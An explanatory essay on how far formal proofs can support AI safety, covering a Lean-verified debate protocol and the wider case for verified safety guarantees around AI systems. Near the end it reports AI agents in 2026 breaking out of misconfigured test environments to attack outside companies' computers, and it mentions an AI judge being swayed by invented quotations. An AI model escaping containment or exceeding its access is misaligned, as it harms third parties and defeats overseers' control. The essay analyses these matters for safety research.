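A theorem can be correctly stated and soundly proved and still describe an idealised situation. An example from AI safety is the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in which a judge settles a long dispute by checking a single step. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean proof of the protocol's correctness. He called the theorem fairly simple and the paper behind it "just a baby step".

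The theorem concerns a long calculation that sometimes consults an oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. In a real debate, a person judging small steps would have to act as the oracle. Whether the calculation's answer is yes or no, an honest debater arguing for that answer wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does.

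A mathematician asked whether the 3/5 figures in the theorem were marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and only needed to be above one half. That is enough because the judge can hold many debates and go with the majority. With 101 independent debates, a 60% chance of the right result becomes about 98%.

The theorem also requires the calculation to be stable, meaning that if every one of the oracle's probabilities shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times that amount, where K is a fixed number. With K = 100, a shift of 0.001 in each of the oracle's probabilities could move the final probability by up to 0.1. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof's page in Reservoir, a directory of Lean software, explains that Irving's Lean proof covers correctness but not the participants' memory use,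 and counts only oracle queries as taking time.

The Lean proof establishes that the theorem's conclusion follows from its definitions. It doesn't establish that a human judge behaves like the oracle in those definitions, which is a question for psychologists. A person's answer may depend on who is speaking or on what they heard ten minutes earlier, and then it lacks the fixed probability that the theorem assumes. A judge with fixed probabilities can still be systematically wrong. If the judge wrongly says yes to a certain kind of step 95% of the time, so does the oracle in the theorem, and the debate correctly reproduces the answer of a calculation that contains the mistake. Repeating the debate 101 times would not correct this error and would only make the wrong answer more certain.

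An experimenter can test for these problems. In Google DeepMind's experiment on mathematics problems, the weakened AI judge was easily swayed by invented quotations and capital letters, so it was very different from the oracle in the theorem.

### Formal guarantees for AI systems

Some people in AI safety want to prove that a particular AI system cannot cause certain kinds of harm. Such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of which outcomes count as harmful, and a proof that, within the model, nothing the system does can lead to those outcomes.

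The best argument for formal verification is that a proof can cover every case, while tests cover only the cases somebody runs. A 100-byte message can take about 10²⁴⁰ forms, too many to test a filter on each, but a proof about the filter can apply to them all, including any a clever attacker would think of. This matters more as AI systems improve, because a system more capable than its testers might find a case they would never try.

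This kind of guarantee also doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote the proof. A company could ask an AI system it doesn't trust to write both a program and a proof that the program is secure, and check the proof with the kernel. Nobody has to understand the inside of a neural network either. It may be enough to prove something about a small program that surrounds the AI system and decides which of its actions to allow.

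Formal proofs took experts years to write, which used to be a strong objection to formal verification. That objection is weaker now. By 2 October 2026, the AI system Axiom Prover had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. Max and Thomas describe investments of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in formal methods, and a push to rewrite the world's important software so that it is secure by construction.

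The main objection is that a proof holds for the real world only to the extent that its model is accurate. Software is the easy case because a program's instructions define what it does, whereas nothing comparable defines the behavior of a human body, a crowd or a laboratory. A proof can establish which bytes leave a server, but proving that an AI system's advice will never help someone cause an epidemic would require a model of biology and of what people do with advice, and nobody has one that is accurate enough.

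Even proofs about software depend on physical assumptions. Max's example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program alters data it has no permission to touch by disturbing the electrical charge in neighbouring cells of a memory chip. A valid proof that the program can't write to those cells would not prevent the attack. Proofs can also miss ordinary software bugs. One tester found two in a program that had been proved correct in Lean. One was a way to make the program stop working, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct.

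Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers don't predict every gust of wind when they design a bridge; they allow for winds stronger than any they expect. A model of an AI system's surroundings could likewise allow for a wide range of possibilities, and the proof would hold for all of them. This is a good answer when the uncertainty concerns the size of something the model includes, but it doesn't help with something the model leaves out. The designers of the Castle Bravo test could have allowed a generous margin on every reaction they had considered and still missed the contribution of lithium-7.

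The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the danger from AI passes through a boundary that can be defined exactly. The breaches in the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked outside companies' computers, did pass through one, since the agents had to send data over a network. Formal methods could well have proved that the test environment's software gave it no route to the internet. But Anthropic's environments were misconfigured, so a proof about the intended configuration would have been true but useless. A proof would have helped only if someone had made sure that its formal model matched the configuration actually running. For an AI system that persuades people or advises a laboratory, there is no comparable boundary to model.

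The state of Lean itself is a reason for caution about timing. Volunteers and developers are using Lean to verify lean4lean, a small program with a precise purpose compared with any AI product. According to Thomas, the theory still to be formalised includes the area behind the Collatz bug. But AI provers have improved so quickly that a forecast based on how long such work used to take is likely to be too pessimistic.
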